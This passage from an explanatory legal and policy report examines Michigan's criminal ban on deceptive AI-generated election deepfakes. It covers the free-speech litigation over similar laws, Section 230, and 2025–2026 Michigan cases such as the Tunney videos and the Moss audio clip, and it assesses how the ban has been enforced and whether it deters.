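Defenders of the ban can argue that it punishes only knowing deception that is likely to change votes. But Mendez wrote in an earlier ruling that even "knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm" have First Amendment protection, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *NorCal Record*. That is too broad as a general rule, because defamation and fraud often consist of such falsehoods, and Mendez accepted in his 2025 order that a state may punish both.

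The unlabelled Keller video might well be defamatory. The ban restricts little or no protected speech when applied to clips like that. But critics can ask why Michigan needs the ban when Keller can already sue for defamation. The best answer is that the ban is meant to protect voters, while a defamation suit compensates one person, perhaps years later. The ban also covers fakes that mislead without defaming anyone, such as a union leader's invented endorsement of a rival, but the First Amendment argument against it is strongest in those cases.

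The requirement of harm to a candidate is another weak point, because Michigan uses nearly the same words that Mendez found vague and biased against criticism. The ban's intent conditions reduce the vagueness, since a person who sets out to deceive voters can hardly claim to have had no fair warning. The state could answer the charge of bias by noting that defamation law also punishes only damaging falsehoods. If a judge still found viewpoint discrimination, the whole ban might be struck down even if some of its uses were valid, because Mendez held that such a law is invalid in all its applications.

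The state would also have to show that counter-speech is not enough. It could cite Clark and Lewandowsky's finding that a deepfake still influences people who have read a specific warning about it. But that finding also creates a difficulty for the state, because the ban permits any deepfake with a proper label, and a label, like a warning, may leave much of the harm in place.

#### The label and parody

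Supporters have always stressed that labeling a deepfake avoids liability. Mendez and Park both treated a compulsory disclaimer as itself a burden on speech, and Mendez wrote that on parody it "would kill the joke". He was considering a notice so large that it would often fill the screen, whereas Michigan's rule on text size is less strict.

A notice throughout a video would still spoil deadpan humor, and the word "parody" alone probably does not convey everything the disclaimer must. But a comedian needs the disclaimer only if the ban's other conditions are met, including an intent to make voters believe the event happened. California's law did not require that intent, and Hawaii's required only recklessness.

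The ban burdens parody mainly by leaving satirists unsure whether it covers their work. Park noted that people had mistaken Babylon Bee stories for real news, so it is risky for satirists to rely on what a reasonable viewer would believe. The Eighth Circuit's reasoning would help a satirist who puts "parody" in the title, but not necessarily someone who reposts the clip without that label.

An express exemption for satire would reduce this risk but might not be enough to uphold the ban. The law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) attributes the California and Hawaii rulings to the lack of such an exemption, but both judges also relied on the availability of less restrictive alternatives and the laws' vague standards. They also objected to special treatment for broadcasters and online services. Michigan's ban has no exemptions for news media or platforms, which helps it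 on that point, though it looks like a defect in other respects.

#### No early court orders

Defenders' clearest answer to the charge of censorship is that the law bars preliminary injunctions. Courts are especially suspicious of orders that silence a speaker before anyone has proved a violation.

A prosecutor can still bring charges in October, though, and the threat of jail may silence people as effectively as an injunction. The bar also makes strict scrutiny harder to pass in one respect. The state has to show that its restriction serves fair elections, and a civil order issued after the vote cannot protect the voters in that election. Michigan would have to argue that the ban deters people from posting deepfakes.

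### Could Michigan's courts narrow the ban?

In *People v. Burkman* (2024), the Michigan Supreme Court preserved another part of the election law by reading it narrowly. Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl, conservative political operatives, had arranged a robocall to nearly 12,000 Detroit-area residents in 2020. It falsely warned that voting by mail would put their details in a database that police would use to pursue old warrants and credit card companies would use to collect debts. Prosecutors charged the men under a provision against influencing voters by "bribery, menace, or other corrupt means or device".

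The court saw that "corrupt means" could cover a good deal of ordinary political speech. It therefore held that when a charge rests only on speech the Constitution would otherwise protect, the speech must be intentionally false and concern voting requirements or procedures, and the speaker must be trying to deter or influence someone's vote.

With the same limit, the ban would cover almost nothing. It might still cover a fake video of a county clerk announcing the wrong election day, but only if the video was also meant to harm a candidate and likely to do so. The Keller video would be lawful. Judges also have less room to read such a limit into the ban, because it spells out what it prohibits, whereas *Burkman* concerned a vague catch-all provision.

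It would be more useful to borrow the court's method and confine the ban to deepfakes that also amount to defamation or fraud. That would answer much of the free speech objection, but the ban would then add little to existing law beyond criminal penalties and the right of other people to sue.

No challenge to the ban appears to have produced a ruling. WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media*, a survey of state laws, mentions litigation over California's and Minnesota's statutes but none over Michigan's. In August 2026, Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* named only California and Hawaii as states where courts had struck down such laws. The ban's intent conditions may help explain the lack of rulings. People who intend to fool voters are unlikely to say so in a complaint, and a satirist who swears that he never means to fool anyone has, by his own account, little to fear from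 the ban. A federal judge might therefore find that the satirist lacks standing, as the Eighth Circuit found with Kohls.

### Platforms and federal law

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally prevents states from treating an online service as the publisher of its users' posts. It was decisive in the challenge to AB 2655, California's platform law, which required services with at least a million users in the state to remove or label deceptive election content and respond to reports within 36 hours. Mendez (2025), in *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction*, barred California from enforcing the law against X and the video site Rumble, without ruling on their free speech claims. California then agreed not to enforce it against any other online service, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble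 Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026).

California has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, arguing that Section 230 protects editorial choices and that AB 2655 leaves platforms none to make. X Corp. replies in *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) that Section 230 forbids taking those choices away. The platforms filed their briefs in March 2026, and no ruling appears to have followed.

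Michigan's ban conflicts less with Section 230 because it does not order platforms to monitor or remove anything. If a prosecutor charged X over a user's deepfake, X could still invoke Section 230, which exempts federal but not state criminal law from its protections. The user who posted the deepfake could not invoke it. Broadcasters have a separate defense for candidates' own ads. Federal law forbids stations to censor these ads, so the Supreme Court held in 1959 that stations could not be liable for defamation in them.

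No federal measure of 2025 or 2026 appears to displace the ban as a whole. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Donald Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and called for legislation to override many of them, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. In September 2026, Shapanka still described an absence of federal rules on AI in elections in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*. Axios reported that House Democrats planned to push a bill on election deepfakes in 2027 if they regained power. The wording of such a law would determine whether it replaced Michigan's ban or operated alongside it.

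## The charge that the ban is too weak, and its record in use

Civil libertarians object that the ban punishes too much speech, but other critics think it does too little to protect voters. It bars plaintiffs from seeking a preliminary injunction, so a civil order will usually come after the election. It covers only AI-made fakes spread near an election to hurt a candidate, and even those are legal if they carry a label. An experiment by Scott Babwah Brennen found that many viewers miss such labels. He also thinks it is a mistake to single out AI, and argues in Jackson's *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it* (2026) that a deceptive fake is equally harmful whether its maker used AI, Photoshop or an actor.

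Critics also doubt that officials will enforce the ban. Michigan News Source warned that if enforcement remains "slow or optional", transparency alone will not protect voters much. It was reporting on fake videos in a state Senate race, the closest thing yet to a real test of the ban.

### The Tunney case

In December 2025, a website and a Facebook page appeared that claimed to support Jason Tunney, a Saginaw lawyer running in the February 3, 2026, Republican primary for the 35th state Senate district. Tunney is a conservative married to a woman, but the pages presented him as gay and as the favorite of a transgender group whose name combined his surname with a slur. Unlabelled AI-generated videos showed him kissing another man and speaking in front of pro-LGBTQ+ messages. The Detroit News reported that the website also had an endorsement, with a fake picture, from "Tomas E.", supposedly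 a gay business owner in Bay City.

The videos seem to meet the ban's conditions. They showed a real candidate doing things he had not done, and whoever made them must have known that. They also appeared within 90 days of a primary with him on the ballot, and were obviously meant to turn conservative voters against him. The best defense would be that the group's name was so crude that a reasonable viewer would have recognized a prank. Andrew Wendt, one of Tunney's Republican rivals, called the videos "childish". But Michigan News Source reported that they confused voters, and people who saw a video away from the group's page might not have realized it was a prank.

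Other parts of the hoax probably fall outside the ban. It does not cover written claims about Tunney's sexuality, and apparently does not cover an invented person such as Tomas E.

Tsernoglou told The Detroit News that she was almost certain the videos broke the law. Bierlein thought they violated the law or at least its purpose, but he was less sure because Michigan had seen so few cases. He also said investigators would probably have to find out who was behind the videos, and it was not immediately clear who had set up the pages.

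The attorney general's press secretary told Michigan News Source that the office had no investigation under way, while Tunney said the Michigan State Police were investigating. Both statements could be true, since the police can investigate without the attorney general. Tunney blamed an unnamed opponent, but all three of his Republican rivals denied involvement.

The pages came down without a court order. The Detroit News reported that one campaign's digital team had repeatedly complained to Meta, which owns Facebook, and to the web company GoDaddy that the pages violated Michigan campaign law. This modestly supports the ban's defenders, because a specific state law may make such complaints more persuasive. But the companies may have removed the pages under their own rules.

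Tunney won the primary with more than 50 percent of the vote in unofficial results, according to Michigan Public's *Table set for high stakes Michigan Senate special election*. The fake videos did not cost him the nomination, but his win would not excuse whoever spread them, because the ban requires only that the videos be reasonably likely to cause harm and change votes.

Tunney also sued for $150,000 in damages. MLive's *State Senate candidate Jason Tunney seeks $150000 in damages in deepfake lawsuit* describes the defendant as a "controversial right-wing personality" whom Tunney accuses of damaging his reputation with the videos. The ban does not provide for damages, so the claim has to rest on other law, most likely defamation.

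Jackson reported in July 2026 that Michigan's AI election law had "only been used once", in a suit by a state Senate candidate. The suit is evidently Tunney's, but the description may overstate the ban's role. Even if Tunney invoked the ban, he could win at most a permanent injunction and his legal costs under it, and the original pages were already gone. No ruling in the case appears to be public.

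Two other Michigan cases, neither brought under the ban, show how slow enforcement can be. In October 2024 Attorney General Dana Nessel sued Donald Peltier, a Massachusetts man whose websites claimed links to the Democratic and Republican parties. In September 2025, ten months after the election, a judge ordered him to take down or block the sites, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Secures Order* (2025).

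The other case involved Chedrick Greene, a fire captain and Tunney's Democratic opponent in the May 5 special election. On January 5, 2026, an advocacy group complained that Greene had broken campaign finance law with an ad that showed him in uniform at a Saginaw fire station. The Secretary of State's office had not resolved the complaint three months later, according to Firehouse's *Political Campaign Ad of Saginaw, MI, Fire Captain Probed* (2026). A candidate who relies on a final decision may well have to wait until after the vote.

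### Fakes that the ban does not cover

In 2024 a video on congressional candidate Anthony Hudson's TikTok account used a fake Martin Luther King Jr. voice to endorse him, as FOX 2 Detroit's *Congressional candidate posts MLK Jr. deepfake endorsement* reported. The video offended many people, but it was probably legal under the ban. The ban requires an intent to harm a candidate, and this video was meant to help one. A prosecutor could argue that helping Hudson hurt his opponents, but would also have to show that a reasonable listener would believe that King, who died in 1968, had endorsed a candidate in 2024.

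U.S. Senate candidate Mike Rogers's 2026 campaign image is an easier case. Axios reported that it went viral because AI had made him look more muscular. The image flattered him and mainly changed his appearance, and legislators had removed appearance from the bill in 2023.

The timing of a fake can also put it outside the ban. After a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the U.S. Senate, condemned the violence but criticized Kirk's rhetoric. Kevin Kijewski, a Republican candidate for attorney general, responded with an AI-generated video of El-Sayed setting a chair on fire, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *US senate candidate El-Sayed touches on AI deepfake spreading online*. El-Sayed said he hoped Kijewski was "kidding around", but warned that many people cannot tell what is real.

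If the 90-day window depends on the targeted candidate's own election, Kijewski posted the video months before the window opened, because El-Sayed's primary was in August 2026. If any Michigan election opens the window, the video may have fallen within it because of the local elections on November 4, 2025. Kijewski could still argue that he was making a point about El-Sayed's rhetoric and did not expect anyone to believe the fire was real. The video's title, "Lighting Fires and Walking Away", supports that reading.

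The ban is weak against early fakes, which can spread for months before the window opens. Reposting one during the window counts as distribution, but the section does not define "distribute", so it is unclear whether leaving an old post online also counts.

Michigan's 90-day period is still longer than Texas's, which is 30 days. In September 2026, Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor of Texas, filed a criminal complaint over AI-generated ads by her opponent, Dan Patrick. She argued that the 30 days should be counted back from the start of early voting (Walker, 2026, *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*). That argument matters less in Michigan because the period is longer.

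The ban also does not cover real footage used in a misleading context. In 2026, Senate candidate Haley Stevens ran ads with a clip of Barack Obama endorsing her in 2018. He had not endorsed her in the Senate primary, and a Detroit City Council member called the ads deceptive, Michigan Public reported. Stevens never claimed that Obama had endorsed her for the Senate. But an old clip could mislead a viewer as badly as a new fake, and even Brennen's broader approach would need careful wording to cover it.

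### Nesbitt's tractor ad

Aric Nesbitt's June 2026 ad with the fake Dana Nessel showed him driving a tractor toward Governor Whitmer as she lay on the ground. The ad included the line "Justice is coming," according to Bridge Michigan.

The ad probably did not violate the ban or need a disclaimer under it. A reasonable viewer would not believe that Nesbitt had tried to run over Governor Whitmer, and she was not a candidate in 2026.

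The problem with the ad was its apparent approval of violence, which a label does not address. Tsernoglou told Bridge Michigan that legislators "hadn't even considered" that AI ads might incite political violence and that she would want to take "a second look" at the issue. The ban targets deception, so new rules on violent ads would need a different justification. They would also have to satisfy *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which lets a state punish advocacy of violence only if it is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. A cartoonish tractor attack would rarely meet that test.

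### When nobody can prove that a clip is fake

The ban works best when everyone agrees that a recording is false. Jeremy Moss, a Democratic state senator running for Congress, faced a harder problem in 2026 with a viral audio clip in which a voice identified as his says the "entire purpose" of his campaign is to keep America supporting Israel. Moss called the clip a fake that promoted the antisemitic idea that Jews are disloyal to their own countries.

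The clip had been online since at least November 24, 2025, when the watchdog group Track AIPAC posted it on Reddit, according to NOTUS's *Michigan Congressional Candidate Says Viral Clip of His Voice Is a 'Fabrication'*. Aisha Farooqi, who was running against Moss in the primary, reposted it on July 21, two weeks before the vote. Moss beat her by more than 26,000 votes. The American Independence Project, an advocacy group, shared the clip on August 7, and it received more than 1.5 million views.

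The July and August posts fell within the 90-day windows before the primary and the general election, so timing would be the easiest element to prove. Moss said that someone had either stitched the audio together or fabricated it completely. If an editor spliced real recordings without AI, the ban does not apply. If AI produced the voice, a prosecutor would still have to prove that the person who shared the clip knew it was false. Farooqi insisted that the clip was real and said that a simple audio analysis would confirm it. If she believed that, she did not violate the ban, even if she was wrong.

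Moss's denial does not settle the matter either. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen warned in Jackson that deepfakes give politicians an excuse to dismiss genuine recordings. If a denial were enough to prove that everyone who later shared a clip knew it was fake, candidates could use the ban to suppress real evidence against them. The knowledge condition prevents that, but it also makes the ban weakest against a convincing fake of unknown origin. The recklessness standard in the original bill would have made a case somewhat easier to prove.

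### Federal candidates and the disclosure law

Moss, El-Sayed and Hudson were all running for federal office. The ban can still apply to fakes about them, because the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Election Law* defines "election" for the section to include federal elections. The disclosure law is in the Michigan Campaign Finance Act, which has its own definition of a candidate. Sam May, the Department of State's press secretary, told Bridge Michigan that this definition excludes candidates for federal office, so the department does not apply the AI labeling rule to them.

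The department's reading differs from what legislators intended, according to Bridge Michigan, and from what people expected when the bills passed. In November 2023, Newsday reported that both state and federal campaigns would have to label AI-generated ads. Under the department's reading, a U.S. Senate candidate's AI-generated ad needs a Michigan label only if it is deceptive enough to fall under the ban and runs during the 90-day window. Neither law may therefore cover a realistic fake in a federal race a year before the election.

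The department had not decided whether the disclosure law covered outside groups' spending on federal races. That issue came up in June 2026, when a supporter of Bridget Brink, a Democratic candidate for Congress, complained that Michigan Values PAC had used AI in an ad attacking Brink without saying so. The group had spent $365,000 on cable ads, including this one, which appeared to show President Trump holding a folder with Brink's picture on it.

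The group denied using AI. Michigan Advance's *Brink attacks Maasdam after supporter files complaint over alleged AI use* (2026) reports that one detection tool rated the video likely human-made and another found no strong signs of AI. Such tools can be wrong, but these results weaken the complaint. If an editor placed Brink's picture on the folder without AI, neither Michigan law applies, even though Trump never held it.

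Henry Yanez, a city council member in Sterling Heights, filed another complaint under the disclosure law. He accused his own city of using AI in advertisements without a label, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Complaint claims Michigan city misled voters with AI images of fantasy projects*. The city expected officials to dismiss the complaint quickly. The ban would probably not have applied, because the images showed projects rather than people.

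The state has received very few complaints about undisclosed AI in ads, though its own count is hard to reconcile with these two. In July 2026, Department of State officials told Bridge Michigan that they had received just one such complaint since the law took effect in 2024, but Brink's supporter and Yanez had each made that accusation. The department may have left out Yanez's complaint because it concerned a city or because officials had rejected it at an early stage, or it may have miscounted.

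The department's count also covers only complaints under the disclosure law. Police, prosecutors and the courts handle violations of the ban, so the count would not necessarily include the Tunney videos, probably the clearest apparent breach so far.

### Has the ban prevented worse?

Bierlein believes it has. He told Jackson that an AI-generated video of Republican politicians making puns about Mike Cox's name could easily have been a realistic one of the same people saying damning things, and he credits the law with preventing that. Tsernoglou had worried about fakes that would trick voters, but much of what Michigan saw in 2026 was over-the-top satire. John Sellek, who runs a Lansing public affairs firm, told Bridge Michigan that the state had not seen a huge number of "fully faked" political ads.

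Some campaigns took the rules seriously. All three AI-generated ads that Nesbitt released in June carried disclaimers, and in one, an AI-generated Nessel told viewers that Michigan law required the disclaimer. Beller called the state's law "really strong" compared with others.

This is some evidence that the laws changed behavior, but weak evidence of deterrence. Nesbitt's ads included a Statue of Liberty that came to life and crushed his political enemies. Labeling them did him little harm, since the ads did not depend on anyone believing them. The campaigns that matter most for deterrence are those that wanted to deceive voters but decided not to, and they have no reason to announce it.

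The popularity of satire may also have little to do with Michigan law. Jackson traced the trend partly to the Los Angeles mayoral race, where a viral ad portrayed Spencer Pratt as Batman. AI video suits that kind of humor, and some campaigns may have copied what was getting attention.

Realistic fakes appeared in other states. In Wisconsin, Republican Congressman Derrick Van Orden posted an AI-generated video in which his opponent, Rebecca Cooke, says she wants to exploit "as much corruption as possible". Her lawyers sent him a cease-and-desist letter, Walker reported. Michigan may have had fewer such videos because of the ban, but a few examples from other states cannot establish that. A fair test would count realistic, unlabelled fakes in Michigan and in similar states without a ban, and account for how competitive their races were.

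There may be few complaints because there are few violations, or because victims do not know about the ban, cannot identify the person responsible or do not want to draw more attention to a fake. Tunney's experience suggests that reporting a page to the company that hosts it can also be quicker than going to court.

No charge, conviction or injunction under the ban appears to have become public by November 2026. Walker's October account of legal threats over campaign deepfakes describes disputes in Wisconsin, Texas and North Carolina, but none in Michigan. A law can deter people without prosecutions if they believe officials would enforce it. In December 2025, though, the attorney general's office said it was not investigating the most obvious potential case, and the police investigation that Tunney described has apparently led to no public charge.

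### Ways to strengthen the ban

As of July 2026, Tsernoglou's proposal to revisit the ban does not appear to have led to a bill to amend it. Brennen's recommendation would change the law more, by extending it from AI to deception by any technical means. Michigan's House passed almost that version in 2023, before the Senate narrowed it. Under the House version, it would not matter whether AI produced the Moss clip, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the clip was false and that whoever shared it knew it was.

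A faster court order would have helped Tunney more if the hosting companies had refused to act. But lifting the bar on preliminary injunctions would remove one of the better defenses of the ban against the free speech objection, and it would not help a candidate who cannot identify whom to sue. For anonymous fakes like those in the Saginaw race, money and staff for investigations might help more than any change to the ban's text.
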